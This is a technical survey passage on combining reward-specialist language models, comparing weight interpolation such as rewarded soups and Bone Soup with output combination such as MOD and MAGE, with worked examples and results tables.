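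The last expression no longer contains the rewards, so a developer who has the specialists can compute the ideal policy for any preference without a reward model or further training.

Suppose a model can give only three answers, the reference model assigns each the same probability, and β = 1. Answer A scores highest on the first reward and B on the second, while C scores close to the highest on both.

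| Answer | R₁ | R₂ | Specialist 1 | Specialist 2 | Average of the two | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 72% | 1% | 37% | 21% |
| B | 0 | 4 | 1% | 72% | 37% | 21% |
| C | 3 | 3 | 27% | 27% | 27% | 58% |

For equal weights, the optimal policy multiplies the square roots of the specialists' probabilities and rescales the results. The products are 0.10 for A, 0.10 for B and 0.27 for C, so C ends up with 58%, although neither specialist gives it more than 27%. Averaging the two distributions leaves C at 27%. *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2025) explains that averaging amounts to picking a specialist at random and using its answer, whereas a product favors answers that all the specialists would give. The averaged distribution scores 2.27 on each reward, exactly on the chord, while the optimal policy scores 2.58.

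The formula holds when every specialist was trained with the same β. If specialist i was trained with βᵢ instead, its exponent should be μᵢβᵢ/β, and a power of π_ref is left over. Using the preference weights μᵢ as exponents would then give a mixture that doesn't match the intended preferences.

It also assumes that each specialist is exactly optimal. Shi and colleagues bound the loss when this is only roughly true. If every log-probability is within L of its ideal value, and the specialists' divergence from the reference is at most C, the penalized reward falls short by at most 2e^C · L, in units of β. This bound is loose. In the example, C is about 0.9, so an error of 0.1 in the log-probabilities could produce a shortfall of up to 0.49, while averaging the two distributions produces a shortfall of only 0.20.

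### When interpolated weights give the same policy

A language model computes a number called a logit for each possible next token, then exponentiates the logits and rescales them to get probabilities. Multiplying powers of the specialists' probabilities is therefore the same as taking a weighted average of their logits. If z(θ) stands for the logits of a network with weights θ, the two methods compute

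- Σ μᵢz(θᵢ) when combining outputs,
- z(Σ μᵢθᵢ) when interpolating weights with λ = μ.

Interpolating the weights and interpolating the logits give the same probabilities for every preference exactly when the logits are linear in the weights between the specialists, apart from a constant added to all the logits, which doesn't affect the probabilities. If a model's three weights are its three logits, for instance, the specialists in the example are (4, 0, 3) and (0, 4, 3), and the midpoint (2, 2, 3) gives C its optimal 58%. Shi and colleagues point out that a language model behaves this way if fine-tuning changes only its final linear layer.

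Fine-tuning normally changes many layers, so the logits change nonlinearly as the weights move. Over a short distance the change is nearly linear, and the lemma in Rewarded Soups that compares averaged weights with averaged predictions relies on this. In *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) found evidence that the approximation also holds inside the network. When they interpolated between models fine-tuned on different tasks from one checkpoint, the interpolated model's features at each layer were often close to the average of the two models' features. Soups of specialists that have stayed close to their shared checkpoint may therefore come near the optimal mixture.

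### The theorem and its counterexamples

Hypothesis 2 of Rewarded Soups, restated for penalized rewards, is that for every preference, some interpolation of the specialists is optimal. Shi and colleagues prove that this hypothesis fails for almost all f-divergence penalties. An f-divergence averages a convex function f of the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) over the reference model's answers, and the KL penalty above is the case f(x) = x log x.

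"Almost all" refers to penalties, not models. For each penalty the theorem covers, there is at least one combination of network, rewards and preference for which no interpolated model is optimal.

For the KL penalty, the counterexample has three answers and three rewards, where reward i is 1 for answer i and 0 for the others. The reference is uniform and β = 1. The network has three hidden units, and specialist i uses only unit i, with a weight of 1 into the unit and a weight of 1 from it to answer i. Interpolation shrinks both weights to λᵢ. The logit is their product, so the interpolated network's logits are λ₁², λ₂² and λ₃².

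For a user with preference weights 0, 1/3 and 2/3, the optimal logits must rise in steps of 1/3, and the smallest ones available are 0, 1/3 and 2/3. The coefficients would have to be the square roots of the logits, so they would add up to at least 1.39. Coefficients must add up to 1, so no interpolation is optimal.

But the soup comes close to the optimum. With λ = μ, it gives the three answers probabilities of 27%, 30% and 42%, while the optimal probabilities are 23%, 32% and 45%. The theorem shows that soups can miss the optimum, but not how often or by how much.

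The result also depends on where the specialists' weights lie. If every specialist had all three hidden units switched on and they differed only in their outgoing weights, their policies would be the same as before, but the interpolated logits would be λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃, and using the preference weights as the interpolation weights would be optimal. The theorem doesn't require the specialists to be close together or to start from the same pretrained model, the conditions under which soups have worked.

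With other penalties, interpolation can fail even when the logits are linear, because interpolating the weights of such a network always gives the product of powers, which is the wrong formula for most of these penalties. For f(x) = −log x, for example, MOD uses a weighted harmonic mean of the specialists' probabilities.

With some penalties, no way of combining specialists can reliably find the best compromise. The KL penalty's slope becomes infinite as an answer's probability approaches zero, so a specialist never completely excludes an answer that the reference model might give. Without this property, which makes f a "barrier function", a specialist can put all its probability on one answer. Suppose two specialists each do this, and that of two other answers, one is worth half a point on both rewards and the other is worth nothing. Swapping the values of those two answers would change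 neither specialist, so no method could identify the right compromise from the specialists' weights or outputs. In the first example, the optimal policy can find C only because both specialists still give it 27%.

### Flipping signs in attention

An attention head multiplies one word's features by a query matrix and another's by a key matrix, and the dot product of the two results sets how strongly the second word affects the first. Reversing the sign of every number in both matrices doesn't change the dot product, because the two minus signs cancel.

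Averaging a head with its flipped copy makes both matrices zero. Every dot product is then zero, so the head spreads its attention evenly over all the words. At other coefficients λ, the dot products are multiplied by (1 − 2λ)². The force shrank in the same way in the balancing robot example, where the cause was permutation symmetry.

Shi and colleagues compared soups with MOD on T5-large, an older and fairly small language model, using one specialist for relevance and one for factual accuracy. The two methods at first performed about equally well. The researchers then reversed the signs of the query and key matrices in the last two layers of one specialist. This left the specialist's outputs unchanged, so it could not affect MOD, but the soups fell noticeably behind.

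Ordinary fine-tuning from a shared start is very unlikely to produce such a flip. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning changed attention weights by about 0.02% in a LoRA run on a 32-billion-parameter model and by 0.11% in full fine-tuning of a 14-billion-parameter model. A flip changes each weight by 200% of its size, more than 1,700 times the larger of these changes. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) found that between 68.5% and 96% of parameters did not change during reinforcement learning, whereas supervised fine-tuning changed most of them. Since a flip has no effect on the reward, gradient steps also do not push the weights towards one.

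Milder mismatches are more plausible after long separate training. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) describes a wider symmetry that includes the flip as a special case, in which multiplying the queries by any invertible matrix can be undone in the keys. Two models could therefore differ by a partial rotation instead of a complete flip. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) reports that aligning such rotations before merging improves the merged model, which suggests that trained models do differ in this way.

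A developer can also introduce a flip deliberately. *Model Unmerging* (2025) proposes inserting matching invertible matrices into a model so that it still works normally but can't be usefully merged. This is unlikely to affect a developer who trains all the specialists, but one who downloads them from elsewhere should test the averaged model.

### Rewarded soups against combined outputs

In their main comparison with soups, Shi and colleagues used PPO to train three specialists from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, one each for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. They used the preference weights directly as the coefficients for both methods and scored the answers to 2,000 prompts with reward models. The last column of the table is the mean of the three scores.

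| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humor | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness specialist | 1.91 | −1.15 | −0.44 | 0.11 |
| Harmlessness specialist | −0.83 | 1.62 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Humor specialist | −0.11 | 0.45 | 1.64 | 0.66 |
| MOD, equal weights | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Soup, equal weights | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Soup at 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.44 |

With equal weights, MOD's mean is 12.8% higher than the soup's, as the paper's abstract reports. However, a soup with only 20% of the helpfulness specialist has the same mean as MOD and nearly the same three scores. Most of the soup's disadvantage at equal weights therefore comes from a miscalibrated coefficient.

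The other results fit this reading. Shi and colleagues tested ten preferences that gave some weight to all three rewards. In every one, the soup was more helpful than MOD but less harmless and less humorous. When the rewards were weighted by the user's preferences, MOD scored higher in seven of the ten.

Both methods did worse on the plain mean than the humor specialist alone. This doesn't contradict the theory, because MOD's formula maximizes the reward minus the penalty, and the specialist may have moved further from the reference model and so incurred a larger penalty. But MOD as implemented picks tokens without defining a policy to sample from, so Shi and colleagues could not measure its penalty or tell from the scores whether it reached the optimum that the formula describes.

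For pairs of these rewards, MOD's front was clearly better than the soup's, although scalarized training beat MOD on harmlessness and humor.

Soups did worse in a test with specialists for helpfulness, complexity and verbosity. The researchers trained these specialists from the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model using a form of DPO, and repeated the test with four penalties, always with equal weights. Each score below is an average over five qualities of an answer, and the last column is the mean of the three specialists' scores.

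| Penalty | MOD | Soup | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 59.5 | 57.8 | 58.1 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 59.4 | 57.6 | 57.9 |
| 0.3-divergence | 56.0 | 54.4 | 55.9 |
| 0.5-divergence | 56.4 | 51.7 | 55.8 |

With the 0.5-divergence, the soup scored below the specialists' mean on all five qualities, a mild interior collapse. The other gaps are small for a test of 200 prompts and could be due to chance.

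MOD, which averages logits, also worked better than averaging weights outside the range between the specialists. Shi and colleagues gave a safety specialist a negative weight, which amounts to asking for harmful answers. At weights of 3 and −2, the soup only repeated a single word, while MOD still produced fluent and increasingly harmful text.

Combining outputs can also fail. It doesn't require networks of the same shape, so Shi and colleagues could combine a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter chat models. The coding model alone solved 41.7% of a set of programming problems. The combination solved 45.1% with 75% of the weight on the coding model, but only 22.0% with equal weights, fewer than any of the three models alone. The share of problems solved was therefore non-monotonic in the coding model's weight, although the equal mixture did well on reasoning and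 safety.

### The price of combining outputs

With MOD, every specialist processes every token, so three specialists need about three times as much computation as a soup, and three times as much memory if they are complete models. Storing them as LoRA adapters on one base model saves most of the memory. The specialists must also divide text into the same tokens. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) explains that token probabilities from models with different tokenizers can't be compared directly, so it first converts them to probabilities over bytes.

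Another difficulty is that MOD chooses one token at a time, while the optimal mixture applies to whole answers. Suppose that answers A and B in the first example both begin with "Yes" and C begins with "No". Each specialist starts with "Yes" 73% of the time, so their combined prediction for the first word is also 73% "Yes". Sampling word by word then gives C only 27%, the same as averaging the two distributions, because the specialists' predictions for the first word don't reflect their disagreement about what follows "Yes".

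C. Shi and colleagues describe a search over several partial answers at once, but they kept only one partial answer at a time in their PPO experiments, and they acknowledge that working token by token may lower performance. Interpolated models also write one token at a time, so an interpolated model would have the same problem if its logits were linear in the weights.

### Later work on combining outputs

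*Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and Zou, 2026) avoids this mismatch for image generators by changing the objective. A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise in many steps, each time drawing a slightly cleaner image from a normal distribution. The paper defines a separate penalized reward for every step, based on how good the final image would be if the pretrained model completed it. The optimal compromise at each step is then the product of the specialists' distributions, which is also normal. Its mean is the average of the specialists' means, each weighted by μᵢ/σᵢ², where σᵢ² is the specialist's variance. The result is exact for this objective, though not necessarily for a reward on finished images.

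The method was tested on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with one reward for matching the prompt and another for beauty. The table gives the two scores in that order.

| Weight on matching the prompt | Combined outputs | Soup |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.40, 0.52 | 0.24, 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.61, 0.26 | 0.38, 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.65, 0.02 | 0.65, −0.12 |

The combined outputs dominated the soup at all three settings, so this gap, unlike the one for Llama 2, is not just due to calibration. At 0.5, each of the soup's scores was below the average of its values at 0.2 and 0.8, which could not happen if the rewards were concave. The two specialists used different noise settings, which may have made their weights harder to average. Generating an image took 10.1 seconds with combined outputs and 5.1 seconds with the soup.

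Other methods try to use less compute. *UniARM* (2026) describes two, GenARM and PARM, which steer a frozen language model using separate models that score each token. GenARM uses one scoring model per objective and combines their scores. PARM combines preference-specific parameters within a single scoring model, so it still interpolates, but in a smaller part of the system.

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, store all the specialists in one language model and give each a short trainable prefix. They train another prefix to produce answers that fail on at least one reward, and subtract its logits from the weighted sum of the others' logits. The prefixes run in one batch, so each token takes about as long as with a single model, but computation still grows with the number of prefixes.

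With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, this method scored higher than scalarized training on both usefulness and harmlessness in three test sets, by at most 0.16 points. In a tool-calling test, raising one reward's weight from 0.25 to 0.55 gave the best result on that reward in all three cases. Liang and colleagues tested too few settings to detect a dip between them and did not compare their method with weight interpolation.

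Unlike MOD's specialists, theirs are also trained together, with every specialist learning from answers generated by the combined policy. When each specialist learned from its own answers instead, accuracy on one measure of tool use fell from 36.2% to 34.6%. The drop is small, but it suggests that specialists combine better when they have been trained on the combined policy's answers.

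## Bone Soup and MODPO: interpolating models trained on mixed objectives

Besides combining outputs, one can reach compromises that a plain soup misses by training each endpoint on a mixture of the rewards before averaging the weights. Each endpoint then starts closer to the compromise. Two results described earlier hint that this could help. Rame and colleagues improved a captioning front by adding a model trained on an equal mix of the rewards, and each of Nie and colleagues' traffic generators had some training on the other's main objective. Two papers test the idea on language models, but only one compares it with interpolation between pure specialists.

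### Backbones instead of specialists

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, explain the idea with a model that has two weights, x and y, and two rewards:

R₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)² and R₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)².

The specialists are at (1, 1) and (3, −1), so a soup at λ = 0.5 is at (2, 0). The best model for a user who weights the rewards equally is at (2, −0.6). Xie and colleagues get much closer by training one model on a 60/40 mixture of the rewards and another on a 40/60 mixture. These models, which they call backbones, are at about (1.8, −0.45) and (2.2, −0.71), and their midpoint is (2, −0.58).

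The backbones help because the best models for the different preferences lie on a curve. R₂ is four times as sensitive to y as R₁ is, so the best y moves quickly towards the second specialist's value as the weight on R₂ rises, while the best x moves at a constant rate. The specialists are the two ends of this curve, and the straight line between them cuts across the bend. The backbones are also on the curve but much closer together, so the line between them stays near the curve.

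The user's weighted reward is −2.60 for the best model and −3.50 for the soup, a shortfall of 0.90. Most of this is due to a miscalibrated coefficient, since the soup would score −2.86 at λ = 0.71, the best point on the same line. The remaining 0.26 is lost because the path is dominated, and no choice of λ can recover it. Averaging the backbones removes nearly all of both losses.

### Solving for the coefficients

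With mixed endpoints, the user's preference can't serve directly as the coefficients. Suppose the backbones are trained on 70/30 and 30/70 mixtures. A developer who gives a coefficient of 1 − λ to the first and λ to the second wants the average mixture to match the user's preference μ, the share of the second reward:

0.3(1 − λ) + 0.7λ = μ, so λ = (μ − 0.3)/0.4.

For a user who wants 60/40, μ is 0.4 and the coefficients are 0.75 and 0.25. For a user who wants 90/10, the coefficients are 1.5 and −0.5. The second case is extrapolation, in which the developer starts at the 70/30 backbone and moves away from the other backbone by half the distance between the two.

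With more objectives, each backbone's training mixture puts a share b on its main reward and divides the rest equally among the others. If these mixtures are the columns of a matrix B, the coefficients are λ = B⁻¹μ. For pure specialists, B is the identity matrix, so λ = μ.

Xie and colleagues use the negative coefficients as they are. In an appendix, they acknowledge that solving for λ can produce them, describe this as a form of extrapolation, and suggest that it may reach good models that ordinary interpolation can't. This suggestion can be checked on their own example. The table shows how far the weighted reward falls short of the best possible value, calculated for 70/30 and 30/70 backbones and for soups of the two specialists.

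| Preference | Backbone coefficients | Bone Soup | Soup, λ = μ | Soup, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| 60/40 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.29 |
| 90/10 | 1.5, −0.5 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 100/0 | 1.75, −0.75 | 0.73 | 0 | 0 |

Bone Soup is almost perfect between the backbones. At a 90/10 preference, it only slightly beats an ordinary soup that sets λ to the preference, and it loses to one with a well-chosen λ. A user who cares only about the first reward should get the first specialist, which an ordinary soup returns exactly but Bone Soup does not.

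Xie and colleagues also prove that Bone Soup beats a soup with λ = μ over a range of preferences, from about 0.12 to 0.88 for these backbones. The proof assumes that each reward has a single curvature, and Rame and colleagues had shown that under this assumption, for every preference, a soup with the right λ is optimal. The theorem therefore proves that Bone Soup is better calibrated than a soup with λ = μ, not that it reaches better compromises. Bone Soup does reach better compromises in the example, but only because the second reward curves more steeply in one direction than in the other.

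Choosing b involves a trade-off, because as b approaches 0.5, the backbones become more alike but the coefficients grow. A user who wants only the first reward needs coefficients of 3 and −2 at b = 0.6, and 5.5 and −4.5 at b = 0.55. Coefficients this large magnify any chance differences between the two training runs. Xie and colleagues also argue against a small b on the grounds that backbones with only minor differences have poor linear mode connectivity. This is doubtful, since models trained on similar rewards should end up closer together and be easier to average.

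### Bone Soup against rewarded soups

Xie and colleagues trained their models with PPO and LoRA on three tasks. They used T5-large for long-form question answering, with rewards for factuality, relevance and completeness. They used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 for an assistant task and for summarizing Reddit posts. For each pair of rewards, they tested 11 preferences from 0/100 to 100/0. The table gives the hypervolume (higher is better here) and an order score, the share of preference pairs for which both rewards move in the requested direction.

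| Rewards | Hypervolume, rewarded soup | Hypervolume, Bone Soup | Order, rewarded soup | Order, Bone Soup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality, relevance | 0.28 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Completeness, relevance | 0.82 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Factuality, completeness | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Helpfulness, harmlessness | 1.06 | 1.24 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Helpfulness, humor | 1.12 | 1.24 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
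| Faithfulness, general quality | 0.61 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Bone Soup had the larger hypervolume for all six pairs. Hypervolume doesn't depend on which coefficients produced which model, so better calibration alone can't easily explain the difference. On the question-answering task, Xie and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds, and Bone Soup's front was better than that of rewarded soups each time. Bone Soup also did better when GPT-4 judged factuality and relevance.

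The order score for helpfulness and harmlessness is direct evidence that a rewarded soup can respond non-monotonically to changes in preference. Eleven preferences make 55 pairs, so a score of 0.84 means about nine pairs were out of order. None of the 11 soups dominated another, so both rewards must have moved the wrong way in those nine pairs. Asking for more harmlessness in those cases produced less of it and more helpfulness. Combining the outputs of specialists trained in the same way produced no reversals.

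Much of Bone Soup's success depends on extrapolation. For each task, Xie and colleagues chose b from 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 by training the backbones for 20% of the usual steps and comparing hypervolumes. With two backbones and three values of b, the trials took about as much compute as 1.2 full training runs, in addition to the two runs that produce the backbones. On the question-answering task, they chose 0.6 for all three pairs of rewards. Only three of the 11 preferences (60/40, 50/50 and 40/60) then lie on or between the backbones, and the other eight require extrapolation with a negative coefficient.

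When Shi and colleagues combined specialists with coefficients of 3 and −2, the resulting soup just repeated a single word. Backbones trained on 60/40 and 40/60 mixtures should be much closer together than specialists, so the same coefficients would move the weights less far. In the two-weight example, these backbones are about a sixth as far apart as the specialists.

Extrapolation was also necessary. When Xie and colleagues merged the backbones with λ = μ instead, the results were worse than Bone Soup's, and worse than a rewarded soup's for factuality and completeness. With b = 0.6, setting λ = μ gives a user who asks for a 90/10 preference the coefficients that Bone Soup would use for 58/42.

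In the two-weight example, extrapolating to 100/0 gave a worse model than the specialist. In the question-answering task it gave a better one, which suggests that the specialists there had not maximized their own rewards. Xie and colleagues found that training on factuality alone moved the model away from its starting point so quickly that it hit the early-stopping limit. Training on a mixture was steadier and produced higher factuality scores, even with less weight on factuality. Some of the gain over rewarded soups may therefore come from steadier training rather than from the endpoints' positions.

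After merging, Xie and colleagues also move the merged model further from the starting model, by 10% to 50% of the distance between them, and choose the amount on validation data. They found that this improved the front for helpfulness and harmlessness, but they don't describe doing the same for the rewarded soups. Isolating the effect of mixed endpoints would require applying this step to both methods or neither.

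### The same group's doubts about control through weights

In October 2025, much of the same group argued in *Merge and Guide* (Xie, Zhang et al., 2025) that merging policies alone can't give precise control, because the path from a model's parameters to its output is too long and complex. Their method, MAGE, starts with a Bone Soup and adds a value model, a second network that estimates the final reward for each possible next token. At every step, MAGE multiplies the Bone Soup's probability for each token by exp(γV), where V is the estimate and γ sets the strength of the guidance.

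The best version of MAGE for each pair of rewards increased hypervolume over Bone Soup by 4.4% for helpfulness and harmlessness, 15.8% for helpfulness and humor, and 4.2% for summaries. These gains are weak evidence for the argument about indirect control, because the value model adds training and runs alongside the policy at every token, so it could improve the results even if merging controlled the policy well.

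MAGE also uses interpolation twice, first to build the Bone Soup that it guides and then to merge the value models for different rewards. When Xie and colleagues guided a single fixed model instead of a Bone Soup, they got only a narrow cluster of compromises, however strong the guidance. They merged the value models with λ = μ. For two pairs of rewards, guidance from the merged value models gave scores above the chord, but for summaries a few points fell slightly below it. The merged value models performed about as well as separate ones whose predictions were combined, and followed the order of preferences at least as well.

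### How MODPO trains a model for one compromise

Tsoi and Dönmez test mixed endpoints differently, by merging models that are already close to the target preference. They train these models with multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO), which Zhanhui Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2024 as an extension of DPO. MODPO produces a model for a chosen mixture of two rewards without reinforcement learning.

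For each pair of answers, DPO looks at how much more strongly the model favors the preferred answer than the reference model does. Call this difference in log-probability d. The loss is −log σ(βd), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and β is again the strength of the penalty. Here the preferred answer is the one people judged more helpful. MODPO replaces βd in the loss with

z = (βd − (1 − w)m) / w,

where w is the weight on helpfulness (so w = 1 − μ) and m is the preferred answer's advantage in harmlessness, according to a separate reward model.

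To see why this works, let h be the preferred answer's advantage in helpfulness. A model that is optimal for the weighted reward has βd = wh + (1 − w)m, and substituting this into the formula gives z = h. The loss therefore compares h with people's judgements of helpfulness, as ordinary DPO would, even though the model optimizes the mixture.

Suppose the preferred answer is more helpful by 2 but less harmless by 4, and w = 0.5. Then βd should be 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 4 = −1. The model learns to favor the other answer, which people found less helpful but which is better for this user overall.

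### Merging neighbours

Tsoi and Dönmez trained LoRA adapters for Alpaca-7B, an instruction-tuned model from 2023, on 9,000 pairs of answers, using six values of w from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. The MODPO formula would divide by zero at w = 0, so there they used an adapter trained with DPO on harmlessness. For targets of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, they merged the two neighbouring adapters in equal parts and also trained a model directly at the target.

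Separate reward models scored 700 answers from each model. In the table, the first number is the reward for helpfulness and the second is the cost, which measures harm, so lower is better. The last column gives the midpoint of the chord, calculated from the neighbours' scores.

| Target w | Trained at target | Merged neighbours | Midpoint of chord |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.22, 2.53 | −0.90, −0.29 | −0.63, −0.14 |
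| 0.3 | 1.24, 5.54 | 1.41, 4.37 | 1.71, 3.96 |
| 0.5 | 3.46, 7.94 | 3.51, 8.09 | 3.45, 7.84 |
| 0.7 | 3.54, 10.58 | 5.09, 10.86 | 5.14, 10.81 |
| 0.9 | 4.75, 11.97 | 6.81, 12.42 | 7.14, 12.48 |

The merged models' average distance from the directly trained ones was 1.11 in reward and 1.18 in cost. Tsoi and Dönmez compare this with using the nearest trained model, which gave distances of 1.06 and 2.32. They detected no difference from the directly trained models in five of ten comparisons for the merged models and two of ten for the nearest model. They point out that failing to detect a difference doesn't show that two models are equivalent.

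These averages leave out the target of 0.5 because a third method had a model trained at that weight. Merging did best at that target, and including the target lowers merging's gaps to 0.90 and 0.97, against 1.06 and 2.28 for the nearest model. The nearest-model figures also depend on an arbitrary choice, because every target was halfway between two trained models and Tsoi and Dönmez always took the one with less weight on helpfulness. Choosing the other model would have given gaps of 1.88 and 1.01.

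The largest gap in reward is 2.06, at a target of 0.9, where the merged model was more helpful than the directly trained model it was meant to match. The directly trained model is the odd one here, since the model trained at 0.8 scored better than it on both reward (5.80) and cost (11.76). The model trained at 0.6 also beats the one trained at 0.7 on both measures. Each model comes from a single training run, so these reversals could be due to chance.

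A user would care more about the weighted score, w times the reward minus (1 − w) times the cost, than about resemblance to a particular model. At w = 0.9, the merged model scores 4.89 and the directly trained one scores 3.08. The merged model scores higher at four of the five targets and slightly lower at 0.5. This score is only a rough guide, because the reward models used for testing may not share a scale with the rewards used in training. Still, it suggests that the reported gaps overstate how much merging harms users.

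The merged models stayed within 0.41 of the chord's midpoint on both scores, so there was no interior collapse. But the study can't show whether mixed endpoints are better than pure ones, because Tsoi and Dönmez didn't merge the models trained at 0 and 1. The model trained at 0 scored −2.24 in reward and −2.37 in cost, and the model trained at 1 scored 8.48 and 13.20. On the line between them, a cost of 9.86 corresponds to a reward of 6.18, while the model trained at 0.6 had the same cost and a reward of only 4.47. An ordinary soup of the two pure models would have dominated the models trained at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 if it had stayed on this line. Even sending each prompt to one of the two pure models at random would give average scores on the line.

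The results have other limits:

- The confidence intervals reflect variation between prompts but not between training runs.
- Tsoi and Dönmez tested only equal mixtures of neighbours, so a dip or reversal elsewhere on the line would have gone unnoticed.
- All the scores come from reward models. In the paper's experiments on another dataset, long and repetitive answers distorted such scores enough to make objectives appear to conflict more than they may have.

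### Averaging the two halves of a LoRA adapter

Both papers merge models trained with LoRA, where averaging the factors B and A separately, instead of their products, adds cross terms. The result then differs from true interpolation by

−λ(1 − λ)(B₁ − B₂)(A₁ − A₂).

The error disappears if the adapters share either factor, and it is small if both factors are similar. At λ = 0.5, it is a quarter of the product of the two differences.

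In the worst case, averaging the factors of two adapters that do exactly the same thing cancels the update. As with the sign flip in attention, reversing the sign of both factors leaves their product unchanged, but averaging an adapter's factors with those of its reversed copy gives zero, so the merged model is the base model. Averaging factors can also make an update too strong. If B and A are single numbers, the pairs (1, 4) and (4, 1) both have a product of 4, but their average factors are 2.5 and 2.5, whose product is 6.25.

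A complete reversal is unlikely when the adapters start from the same values. LoRA training normally initializes A randomly and B to zero. If two specialists start with different random values, their A factors have little in common, and averaging the factors at λ = 0.5 leaves each specialist's own update at a quarter of its strength instead of half. The cross terms make up the rest of the merged update.

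*Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025) reports that merging the factors separately typically lowered performance by more than 10% on average, compared with merging the products. *Amortizing Federated Adaptation* (2026) studies adapters that users train on their own data. It calls the cross terms "chimeric" because they combine factors trained on different data, and argues that these terms make averaging the factors work poorly when the users' data differ. Specialists trained on opposed rewards should face a similar problem, although neither paper's argument is about preferences.

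Tsoi and Dönmez appear to average the adapters' factors, but this seems to have done little harm. If the adapters had cancelled out, the merged models would have behaved like plain Alpaca at every target, but their scores followed those of the neighbouring adapters. Tsoi and Dönmez used the same random seed throughout, so the A factors probably started identical, and neighbouring adapters were trained on similar mixtures.

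*Bone Soups* gives its formula for whole models and doesn't say how the adapters were averaged. If Xie and colleagues averaged the factors, extrapolation would have magnified the error. With coefficients of 1.5 and −0.5, the error is three times as large as at the midpoint, and with 3 and −2 it is 24 times as large. A developer can avoid the problem by adding the weighted products of each adapter's factors to the base model's weights. Stacking the factors side by side gives exactly the same sum and keeps the result as an adapter, but doubles the adapter's size when there are two specialists.

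## Conditional Language Policy: training adapters to be mixed

Bone Soup moves the endpoints closer to the compromise, but its training never runs the averaged model. Joint training does run it, mixing the adapters in various proportions while they are still learning and adjusting them according to how well each mixture performs. *Conditional Language Policy* (Wang, Kidambi and colleagues, 2024) proposed a general framework of this kind for language models. The most detailed comparison with separately trained adapters comes from LambdaMix, a 2026 method. The jointly trained adapters did better, but joint training explains only part of the gap.

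### Training the line instead of its ends

Let θ₀ be the starting model, and τ₁ and τ₂ the updates that training makes for the two rewards. Joint training repeats four steps:

1. Choose a preference weight μ.
2. Mix the updates at λ = μ, which gives the model θ₀ + (1 − μ)τ₁ + μτ₂.
3. Let this mixed model answer some prompts, and score the answers on (1 − μ)R₁ + μR₂.
4. Adjust τ₁ and τ₂ together to raise that score.

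If g is the gradient of the weighted reward at the mixed model, τ₁ receives the gradient (1 − μ)g and τ₂ receives μg. At μ = 0.5, both updates therefore respond equally to the midpoint model's performance. Separate training raises R₁(θ₀ + τ₁) and R₂(θ₀ + τ₂). Neither expression contains both updates, so separate training does not distinguish two specialists with a useless midpoint from two equally good specialists with an excellent one. The balancing robot's policies P and Q had a useless midpoint, so joint training would give that pair a low reward whenever μ is near 0.5.

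Joint training can also improve a path that is merely dominated. In the two-weight example from the section on Rewarded Soups, the specialists are at (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the best compromises lie on a curve rather than on the line between the specialists. Suppose we choose both endpoints to maximize the weighted reward, averaged over all preferences from 0 to 1, with λ = μ throughout.

| | Separate specialists | Trained together | Best possible |
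|---|---|---|---|
| First endpoint | (0, 0) | (−0.06, 0.64) | |
| Second endpoint | (1, 1) | (0.36, 1.06) | |
| Midpoint's score on each reward | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| R₁ for a user who wants only R₁ | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Average shortfall over all preferences | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0 |

Training moves the endpoints so that the line between them runs close to the curve. This helps users who want a compromise a lot, but slightly hurts users who want only one reward, because neither endpoint specializes in a single reward any more. The result is also calibrated, because training pairs each μ with the same λ that users will get. But the path is still a straight line, so it can't follow a sharply bent curve.

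### What Conditional Language Policy conditions

Wang and colleagues include Alexandre Ramé, the first author of Rewarded Soups. Their framework can give a model the preference in its prompt or through its parameters. In both cases, the preference also sets the weights on the rewards during training.

The parameter version requires choosing which weights should depend on the preference. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) follows the same general idea and divides the network into a conditioned part and a shared part. Each weight in the conditioned part has a base value and several trainable updates, which the model mixes for each request. The shared part is the same for everyone and is trained on all requests. If the whole network is conditioned, the model has the same form as a rewarded soup and differs only in its training. If none of it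 is, the preference can act only through the prompt. A larger conditioned part gives the preference more ways to change behaviour but takes more memory.

Wang and colleagues tested their models on two summarization datasets. They report that the models were steerable and that they outperformed and Pareto-dominated existing approaches to multi-objective fine-tuning. Rewarded soups had done well against scalarized training on summarization, so they were hard to beat there. But the summarization results don't show how well the method would balance helpfulness against harmlessness in a chat model.

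### LambdaMix and separately trained adapters

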